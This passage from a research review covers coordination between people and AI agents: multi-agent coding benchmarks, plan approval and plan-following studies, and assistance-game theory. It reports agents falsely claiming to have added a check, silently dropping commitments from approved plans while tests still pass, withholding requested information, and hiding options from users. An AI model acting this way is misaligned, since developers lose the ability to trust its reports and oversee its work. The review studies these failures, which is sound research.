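| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 15% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 3% | 5% |

Messages made no significant difference to success for any model, even though the agents spent as much as a fifth of their actions on them. For four of the five models, messages reduced merge conflicts, in which both agents change the same lines in ways that the software cannot combine. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs where an agent stated a plan in the first turn, and in 51.5% of the others.

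Agents can avoid a conflict just by agreeing on where each will edit, but to succeed they also have to agree on what the code should do. In one failed run, two agents had to add options to the same function. They exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers and who would edit which part. One agent reported that a new option was on by default when it should have been off, and neither corrected the mistake.

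The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down:

- In 42%, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work were not happening.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26%, the agents left out important information or did not answer each other's questions.

Only the last group resembles a hidden intention. In about three quarters of these failures, an agent had stated its intention, but either its partner failed to take it into account or the agent did not carry it out. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program did not contain the check. The partner could not have discovered this because it could not open the other agent's copy.

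Both partners were machines, so these results apply to people only by analogy. A programmer who doubts that the assistant has added a check can usually open the file and look, and may remember next time that the assistant was wrong. The gap between one agent and two also does not isolate the harm from hidden intentions, because an agent working alone, like the single planner in PARTNR, knows every part of the job and does not have to divide it with anyone.

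### Unshared information and misread messages

An agent may leave its partner uninformed because it can't do the job properly, or because it doesn't share what it knows even though it can. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separated these two causes. Ten copies of one model had to complete tasks using pieces of information that other copies held. The copies lost nothing by sharing, and each had instructions to maximize the group's revenue.

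Copies of OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result. When software answered all requests automatically, they reached 95%, so they could request and use information. When software made the requests and the copies only answered them, they reached 15%. Most of the loss therefore came from copies not sending the information that others had requested. GPT-4.1-mini reached 14% even with automatic answers, so its main problem there was a lack of ability.

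A message can also be truthful and still mislead. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) had 32 models solve mazes in pairs, with each partner able to see about half of the map. Most did worse in pairs than when one agent had both halves. In one exchange, an agent used "(1,2)" to mean row 1, column 2, and its partner took it to mean column 1, row 2. Neither noticed at first, because their start at (1,1) and their goal at (5,5) read the same either way.

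Newer systems have reduced some of these losses. *Relic* (2026) reports results on 47 CooperBench tasks, all run with Claude Opus 4.6. One agent working alone succeeded on 26 tasks, an ordinary pair on 13, and a pair organized by the Relic system on 28. In the Relic pair, each agent owned one feature and neither was in charge. The two extra successes don't show that this pair was better than one agent, but it avoided the usual drop in success from working in pairs without a change of model.

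Some recent models also share information without being told to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could leave notes for each other in a shared store. Agents using GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 trials, while those using one of Google's Pro models never did. In the main study, the difference was mostly in whether agents wrote notes, not in whether they read them.

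Agents that communicate can still do worse than agents that follow a shared plan. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated physical tasks, found that messages raised average success from 36.7% to 39.6%, while a single planner for all the agents reached 48.0%.

### Plans that people approve in advance

Programmers now often hand a whole feature to an agent instead of editing beside it. A moving cursor is of little use to someone who has gone to do something else, so these tools rely more on showing the plan before work starts. In the "plan mode" of Claude Code or Codex, the agent reads the program and writes a plan describing which files it will change and how. The developer can approve the plan or ask for changes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a design in which the part of the agent that writes the plan can only read files, so it cannot start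 editing early. After approval, the agent tracks its progress with a task list.

A plan preview can prevent trouble only if someone reads it. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten people who develop software with coding agents. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or just approving them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to check the code later. One read at most a page, and later found that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes. Another had become used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". A robot that confirms every spoken request risks creating the same habit.

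Skipping the plan is not always careless. One interviewee spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line. Another barely looked at the code because the plan had already described it, which works only if the agent followed the plan.

Progress reports may get even less attention than plans. Felder and colleagues cite a 2026 interview study in which experienced developers rarely monitored agents while the agents worked. Some treated the plan as a substitute for the work and assumed the agent had followed it, which saved them some code review.

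To see whether a better format would help, Felder and colleagues built a tool, also called Waypoint, that marks the agent's assumptions and main decisions and lists the checks it must pass. Developers can comment directly on any part of the plan. Sixteen developers planned one new feature for a bookmark manager with Waypoint and another with ordinary plan mode. Half worked with Claude Sonnet 5 and half with GPT-5.6 Sol.

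| | Plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising | 8.2 min | 18.0 min |
| Requests, questions and other comments | 54 | 83 |
| About what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| About tests and other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Willing to let the agent carry out the plan (out of 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

Developers took more than twice as long with Waypoint, including the time the agent spent revising, and more of their comments were about what the software should do and how to test it. But in seven of the 32 sessions, across both tools, they made no comments.

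Fifteen of the 16 participants said that Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But their scores on a three-question quiz about the program and the plan did not differ significantly between the tools. A quiz that short could have missed a real improvement. A well-organized plan may also have made people more confident without teaching them much more.

It is less clear how much plans improve the finished work. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plan files saved in open-source projects. The plans most often covered the steps, the files involved and the tests. The study describes the plans' effect on outcomes as the most pressing open question.

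### Whether the agent follows the plan

After the developers had approved the plans, Felder and colleagues had the agents carry out all 32 without human involvement. They then checked whether the agents followed 51 commitments that developers had added during review, such as a particular behavior or test. The agents followed 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones.

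Six of the seven broken commitments in plan mode concerned tests, final checks or doing the work in small steps. For example, one developer asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement, and the agent put this in the plan but never did it. In the seventh case, a developer wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the program one by one, so the plan called for a shared module that all 83 would use. The agent created the module, connected it to one place and changed the others individually.

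All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests of the required behavior, including one whose agent had stopped halfway and left out the planned changes to the website and the mobile app. Someone who saw only the test results would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had abandoned the plan.

Waypoint's better record may not be due to people reading more carefully, because the tool also instructs the agent to attach evidence that it has passed each check. That instruction could make the agent keep more commitments, regardless of who wrote them. The two sets of commitments also differed in kind, and often several came from the same session. Waypoint plans also took longer and cost more for agents to carry out, averaging 21.7 minutes and $4.15, compared with 15.0 minutes and $3.29 for ordinary plans.

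The two-job example shows why reliability matters so much. There, a signal took 2 seconds, waiting took 4, and choosing the same job as the agent lost 10. If the agent does what it announced with probability *q*, a person who relies on the signal loses an average of

2 + 10 · (1 − q)

seconds. At 94%, the rate for Waypoint plans, this is 2.6 seconds. At 61%, the rate for ordinary plans, it is 5.9 seconds, so the person would do better to ignore the agent and wait. The signal beats waiting only if the agent keeps its word more than 80% of the time. The rates for coding commitments would not carry over to such a simple choice, but an announcement from an unreliable agent can clearly be worse than silence.

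Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied plan-following on a much larger scale, with 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix reported faults in software. The agents did not write these plans themselves. Their instructions told them to find the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a new test, fix it, and check the fix. The researchers scored each run by

compliance = (coverage × order × focus)^(1/3)

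Coverage is the share of planned steps that the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Focus is the number of planned steps divided by the number of distinct steps in the plan, the run or both. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and stops has a coverage of 0.5, an order of 0.5 and a focus of 1, which gives a compliance of 0.63. One that follows all four planned steps and also runs the project's existing tests scores 0.93, even though running those tests is useful.

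Three of the four models tended to skip reproducing the fault. GPT-5 mini did so mostly on easier problems, where the report often contained enough information to find the fault. All four models fixed fewer faults without the plan, even those that had followed it loosely. They fixed more when the researchers repeated the plan every five steps, which fits the idea that a plan loses influence as the record of a long run fills with other text. These models were smaller or older than the best available in late 2026, which may follow plans more closely. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), which concerns written project instructions, still describes leading models' compliance as imperfect.

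Departing from a plan can be the right choice. Liu and colleagues found 31 cases across the four models in which an agent consistently fixed a fault only when it had no plan. With the plan, agents often wrote a faulty test to reproduce the problem, then kept changing the program without getting it to pass. They skipped the test and fixed the fault when they had no plan, though they may have seen some of the solutions in training.

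A developer who has approved a plan that includes that test may be relying on the test to catch the same fault next month. Even if the agent drops the test for a good reason, the developer needs to know that it is missing.

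## Whether a helper that infers goals perfectly still has to reveal its own plan

A coding agent can understand exactly what a developer wants and still drop a test the developer was relying on. A formal model can isolate this problem because we can assume the helper knows the goal and see what still goes wrong.

The usual model is the assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe it as a game between a person and an assistant with these parts:

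- A set of states *s*, which are the situations the world can be in.
- A set of actions for the person, a_H, and another for the assistant, a_A.
- A rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- A goal θ, which only the person knows at the start. In a coding task, θ could be the tests that the finished program has to pass.
- A reward R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), which both players receive.

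Each player follows a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The person's policy can depend on θ, but the assistant's can depend only on what has happened so far. Together they try to maximize the expected value of

R₁ + γ · R₂ + γ² · R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward at the first step, R₂ the reward at the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The two players never have conflicting interests, so any loss comes from what one of them doesn't know.

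### Two equally good plans

Suppose a person wants soup and salad for dinner, and her helper has correctly inferred this. Each of them has time to make one dish. The table shows the reward they share.

| | Helper makes soup | Helper makes salad |
|---|---|---|
| Person makes soup | 0 | 1 |
| Person makes salad | 1 | 0 |

Two joint plans score 1, and neither is better than the other. If the person cannot tell which one the helper is following, she may as well toss a coin. If the helper makes salad with probability *p*, their average score is then

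½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

If the helper doesn't reveal its plan, it and its partner fail half the time whatever it does. Better inference cannot help, because the helper already knows the goal. Telling its partner "I'll make the salad" would raise the score to 1.

This is the two-job example again, without the option of waiting. The problem would disappear if the person could see the helper wash the lettuce before she had to start, or if both knew that one plan was clearly better, for instance because the helper always burns the soup.

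Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, point out that an assistance game can have several distinct optimal pairs of policies. Standard solutions avoid mismatched policies by choosing both together, as if one planner had written instructions for both players. Either row of instructions solves the dinner game, but only if both cooks follow it.

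Emmons and colleagues also prove that a person who knows the assistant's policy, or only how likely each possible policy is, can form calibrated beliefs about the world, so that whatever she considers 70% likely is true 70% of the time. But a person with calibrated beliefs can still miscoordinate with the helper. If she correctly believes there is a 50% chance that it is making salad, she will end up with two salads or two soups half the time.

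### Letting the person plan for both

The person can also choose the plan and leave the assistant to infer it. The assistant in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) works this way. It assumes that the person plans for both of them, does her own part, and sometimes asks the assistant to do its part. It applies the noisy-rational model to both partners' actions together, so it treats her as most likely to plan the pair of actions that reaches her goal with the least effort.

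The assistant uses what the person does and says to update its belief in each goal on its list and in the plan that goes with it. A language model estimates how likely she would be to use those words if she had a given plan. The assistant then picks the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals that remain possible.

For example, if someone puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", the assistant should bring three of each. Sometimes the assistant can help without working out the exact goal. In one test problem, a player asks the assistant to unlock a red door when there are two. One leads to both of the gems she might want, so the assistant unlocks that one.

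An assistant can infer the wrong goal if it treats its own behavior as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose the person wants one of two gems and her moves so far fit both. One gem is behind a locked door, and a sensible joint plan would have the assistant fetching the key on 90% of turns. The other is in the open, and the assistant would be fetching something on only 10% of turns. If the assistant has stood still for two turns because it was unsure, and it counts this as evidence, the gem in the open becomes 81 times as likely as the other. The assistant would then conclude that she doesn't need help and keep standing still while she waits at the locked door.

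An outside observer who assumed that both players were following a shared plan could reasonably draw that conclusion. But the assistant stood still because it was unsure, not because of the person's plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat its actions as interventions and update only on the person's actions and words, so the odds in the example stay even. The person may still misread the pause, since the assistant cannot tell her that it is unsure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave clarifying questions to future work.

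One hundred people recruited online each saw 15 of 30 problems in a game with doors, keys and gems, and chose which gems the player might want and how the assistant should help. The assistant's answers correlated with people's average answers at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for a typical participant's answers. The assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 74% when it used both words and actions, 55% when it used only words, and 31% when it used only actions.

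These people acted as judges rather than as the assistant's partners. To measure how useful the help was, the researchers used a simulated player that followed a joint plan unless the assistant was clearly not following it. With this player, the versions that used only words or only actions took 26% to 68% more steps. The results are good evidence that the assistant infers goals much as people do, but the simulated player already had a plan for both sides, so it never had to work out what the assistant would do next.

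### A helper with the right goal that hides information

Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant can want what a person wants and still withhold information from her. They study assistance games in which each player sees only part of the world. They define an action as *interfering with observations* if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person strictly more information. One signal gives strictly more information than another if someone could produce the second from the first, for instance by crossing out lines, but could not produce the first from the second.

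In their main example, a programmer asks her computer which versions of CUDA she can install. (CUDA is software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips.) Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of her software. It cannot send her a message, but it can remove versions from the list. Suppose four versions are available and one is compatible. With the full list, she picks at random and succeeds 25% of the time. If the assistant removes the three incompatible versions, she always succeeds. The assistant could leave the list alone, but every optimal solution to this game involves removing versions.

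Whether the short list counts as less information depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which the full list didn't show. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which applies to the assistant's whole policy, and prove that some optimal solution always avoids interference in that sense. If she doesn't know the policy, she can still install the right version by taking the list at face value. But if she later needs one of the missing versions for a different machine, she may well conclude that it isn't available.

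The assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if it knows nothing that the person doesn't, or if it can send her messages freely. In the example, it could tell her which version to install. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

An assistant may also interfere in order to learn what the person wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that both lack graphics chips, and the assistant will later have to choose a computer for her. To learn whether she prefers one with graphics chips, the assistant makes one of the two look as if it had them and watches which she picks. This works if she takes the one she likes better. If she can state her preference and the assistant can also send her messages, there is an optimal solution without interference. The two could also share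 a code in which choosing the first computer means "I prefer graphics chips". That would be optimal in theory, but it is a private convention like those that cooking-game agents develop, and Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible for a person.

Their last reason depends on how people make mistakes. A person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which setting is better. After reading the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average. With β = 1 in the noisy-rational model, the scores are as follows.

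| What she reads | Value of the better setting | Chance that she picks it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

The manual averages 3.86, so the assistant does slightly better by showing her the summary. This difference comes entirely from the model's assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. Emmons and colleagues attribute it to a long manual being easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include the length of the page. A person who always picked the better setting would average 4 with either page, and one who made mistakes 5% of the time regardless of the stakes would average 3.8 with either. So the incentive to show the summary disappears under other, quite ordinary rules for human choice.

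The gains from hiding options can be small even when the assistant knows something useful. Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for two of them and can hide products. If the person always picks the visible product with the highest first number, the expected value is 1.33 with nothing hidden, 1.35 with the least promising product hidden and 1.21 with four hidden. If she picks at random, hiding four products raises the expected value from 1.00 to 1.21, because the assistant then chooses for her.

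### Building a house with a helper that guesses well

Until recently, most of the assistance games that researchers had solved had only a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for a version of the building game Minecraft in which the goal is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Only the person sees the blueprint. The assistant predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, then searches for a good sequence of actions.

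To train the assistant, the researchers built a simulated person by combining planning with imitation of recordings of five people in 18 building sessions. The assistant then learned a best response to this model, meaning the policy that earns the most reward with that particular partner. When there are several good plans, the assistant can learn which one people usually follow. If people usually outline the foundation first, for example, it learns to wait for the outline and then dig. This depends on the model's accuracy, and assistants trained with purely reward-maximizing partners did worst when paired with other simulated people.

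Sixteen people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with this assistant, with an assistant that imitated a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. On a scale of 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness, this assistant scored 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human 4.0. People placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with this assistant than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls one block too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

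A helper that never announces its plans can therefore be quite useful. But this game is forgiving, because two builders on the same wall can usually place different blocks, and a mistake takes one action to undo. The measure of effort also counts only blocks placed and broken, so it leaves out any time a person spends standing still to see where the assistant is going. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people whether they could predict what the assistant would do, but they did not compare versions that revealed more or less of their plans. The human expert may have done better because of more accurate guesses, or because people found a human easier to predict.

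### When each side reasons about the other

People who know that someone is trying to infer their goal can choose actions that make the goal clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work out what this could achieve in a small block-building game. The game starts with a stack of two blocks. The person adds one block, then the robot sees where it went and adds the last one. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1.

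| Person's block, robot's block | Score if she wants A | Score if she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Shape B has two equally good plans, as the dinner did, but they cause no trouble here because the robot sees the person's move before making its own. The hard part is telling shape A from shape B.

A robot that assumes the person builds as if she were alone will expect her to choose the side every time for A and half the time for B. If it starts with a belief *b* in shape A and sees her put a block at the side, its new belief is

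b / (b + ½ · (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With *b* at 20%, this comes to 33%, so the robot still assigns B the higher probability and puts its block on top. Whenever *b* is below a third, a person who wants A cannot get it, however carefully she chooses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term.

The person could do better by anticipating how the robot will react. Since top and side are equally good for B, she loses nothing by always choosing top when she wants B and choosing side only when she wants A. A robot that expects her to do this can infer the goal after one move, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution in any game where the person can signal every goal without losing anything.

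But the robot now depends on the person having done the reasoning. Suppose people want A 20% of the time and build as if they were alone. The first robot always gets B right and A wrong, so it succeeds 80% of the time. The second always gets A right, but it mistakes B for A whenever someone who wants B starts at the side, so it succeeds 60% of the time. If people signaled their goal, it would succeed every time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the second robot is still preferable because it leaves the person able to get any shape she wants. That holds for someone who has learned how the robot interprets her moves. They did not test it with people, so it is unclear how many would learn this, or how quickly.

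### Learning each other's habits

Partners who work together repeatedly might not need to know each other's policies at the start. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a game with many rounds. In each one the person has a possibly new preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action but not the preference and responds. Both then see the reward. They measure the pair's loss as

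regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward received)

Their algorithms make the average regret per round shrink towards zero for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If the best pair of policies would average 0.9 a round, this guarantees a long-run average of at least about 0.57. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The limit exists because good joint policies are hard to find, even if one planner controls both players.

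In the proof, the person's algorithm computes a pair of policies, one for each player. It follows its own policy, while the assistant learns the other from the rewards. The assistant has to catch up each time the person's algorithm switches to a new pair, so the person's policy should be stable and the assistant's should adapt quickly. If the assistant needs 20 rounds to catch up, five switches in 1,000 rounds spoil at most 100 of them, but 50 switches could spoil them all.

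A policy can be stable even when preferences change. A cook might put the knife to the left of the chopping board when she wants onions and to the right when she wants carrots. Her policy is stable as long as left and right keep those meanings, even if she wants something different every evening.

Learning is also faster if the two agree beforehand on a code that translates the person's sequences of actions into policies for the assistant. Leaving aside slowly changing factors, halving the guaranteed bound on average regret takes 16 times as many rounds without the code but only four times as many with it. The assistant does not have to reveal its plan in either case, because it is learning to fit the person's. However, a real cook would not run the person's half of the algorithm, and she might well change her habits if the assistant kept getting things wrong.

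### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant could also avoid guessing goals and try to leave the person able to reach whatever she wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, do this with *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions can affect where she ends up. The empowerment of a state *s* is

E(s) = max [ H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s) ]

Here A is a sequence of her next T actions, S_T is the state she ends up in, and H measures uncertainty. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. If each sequence of actions always leads to the same state, the second term is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach. If she is boxed in on all sides, she can reach only one state and her empowerment is 0 bits. If the assistant moves a box so that she can reach eight states, it rises to 3 bits.

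Du and colleagues compared an empowerment assistant with one that infers goals, in a simulated grid where four blocks trapped a person in the center. When the goal-inference assistant had only two possible goals to consider and one was right, it always succeeded, and the person took an average of 2.6 steps. When every square was a possible goal, it succeeded only half the time. It sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted, and the person then stood next to the block, giving no further clue about the goal. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, though the person took an average of 4.8 steps.

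The researchers also had 20 people play a game in which they land a spacecraft with help from a copilot that cannot see the landing site. They trained one copilot only to land successfully and gave the other an extra reward based on a rough measure of empowerment. People landed 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other, and they said the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. It mostly steadied the craft, and people can easily work with that kind of help without an explanation. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented people from landing.

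This kind of help avoids wrong guesses, but it would not settle who makes the soup. The person has the same number of options left whichever dish the helper chooses, so the helper has no reason to prefer either plan and she cannot predict its choice.

### Other people in the room

Most work on empowerment has considered one person and one helper. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, add a bystander whom the assistant is not trying to help. They measure the harm as

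(bystander's empowerment with a randomly acting assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant)

with each term added up over a whole episode. If the result is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. They generated 400 small grids with movable boxes, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and trained assistants either to maximize the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

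| What the assistant can do | Maximizes empowerment | Infers the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The goal-inferring assistant had the higher rate in every row, and significantly higher in the last two. The criticism therefore applies to helping one person in a shared space in general, not to empowerment in particular. The definition counts any loss, however small, so the rates do not measure how much the bystanders lost. All the people were simulated, and the bystanders never adapted to the assistant.

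Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 grids where the ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result.

Announcing the assistant's plan would help some of these bystanders. In one grid, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal, while the bystander kept trying to get there. A person who knew the assistant was going to stay might have done something else. In another grid, the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user, and knowing this in advance would not have let the bystander move.
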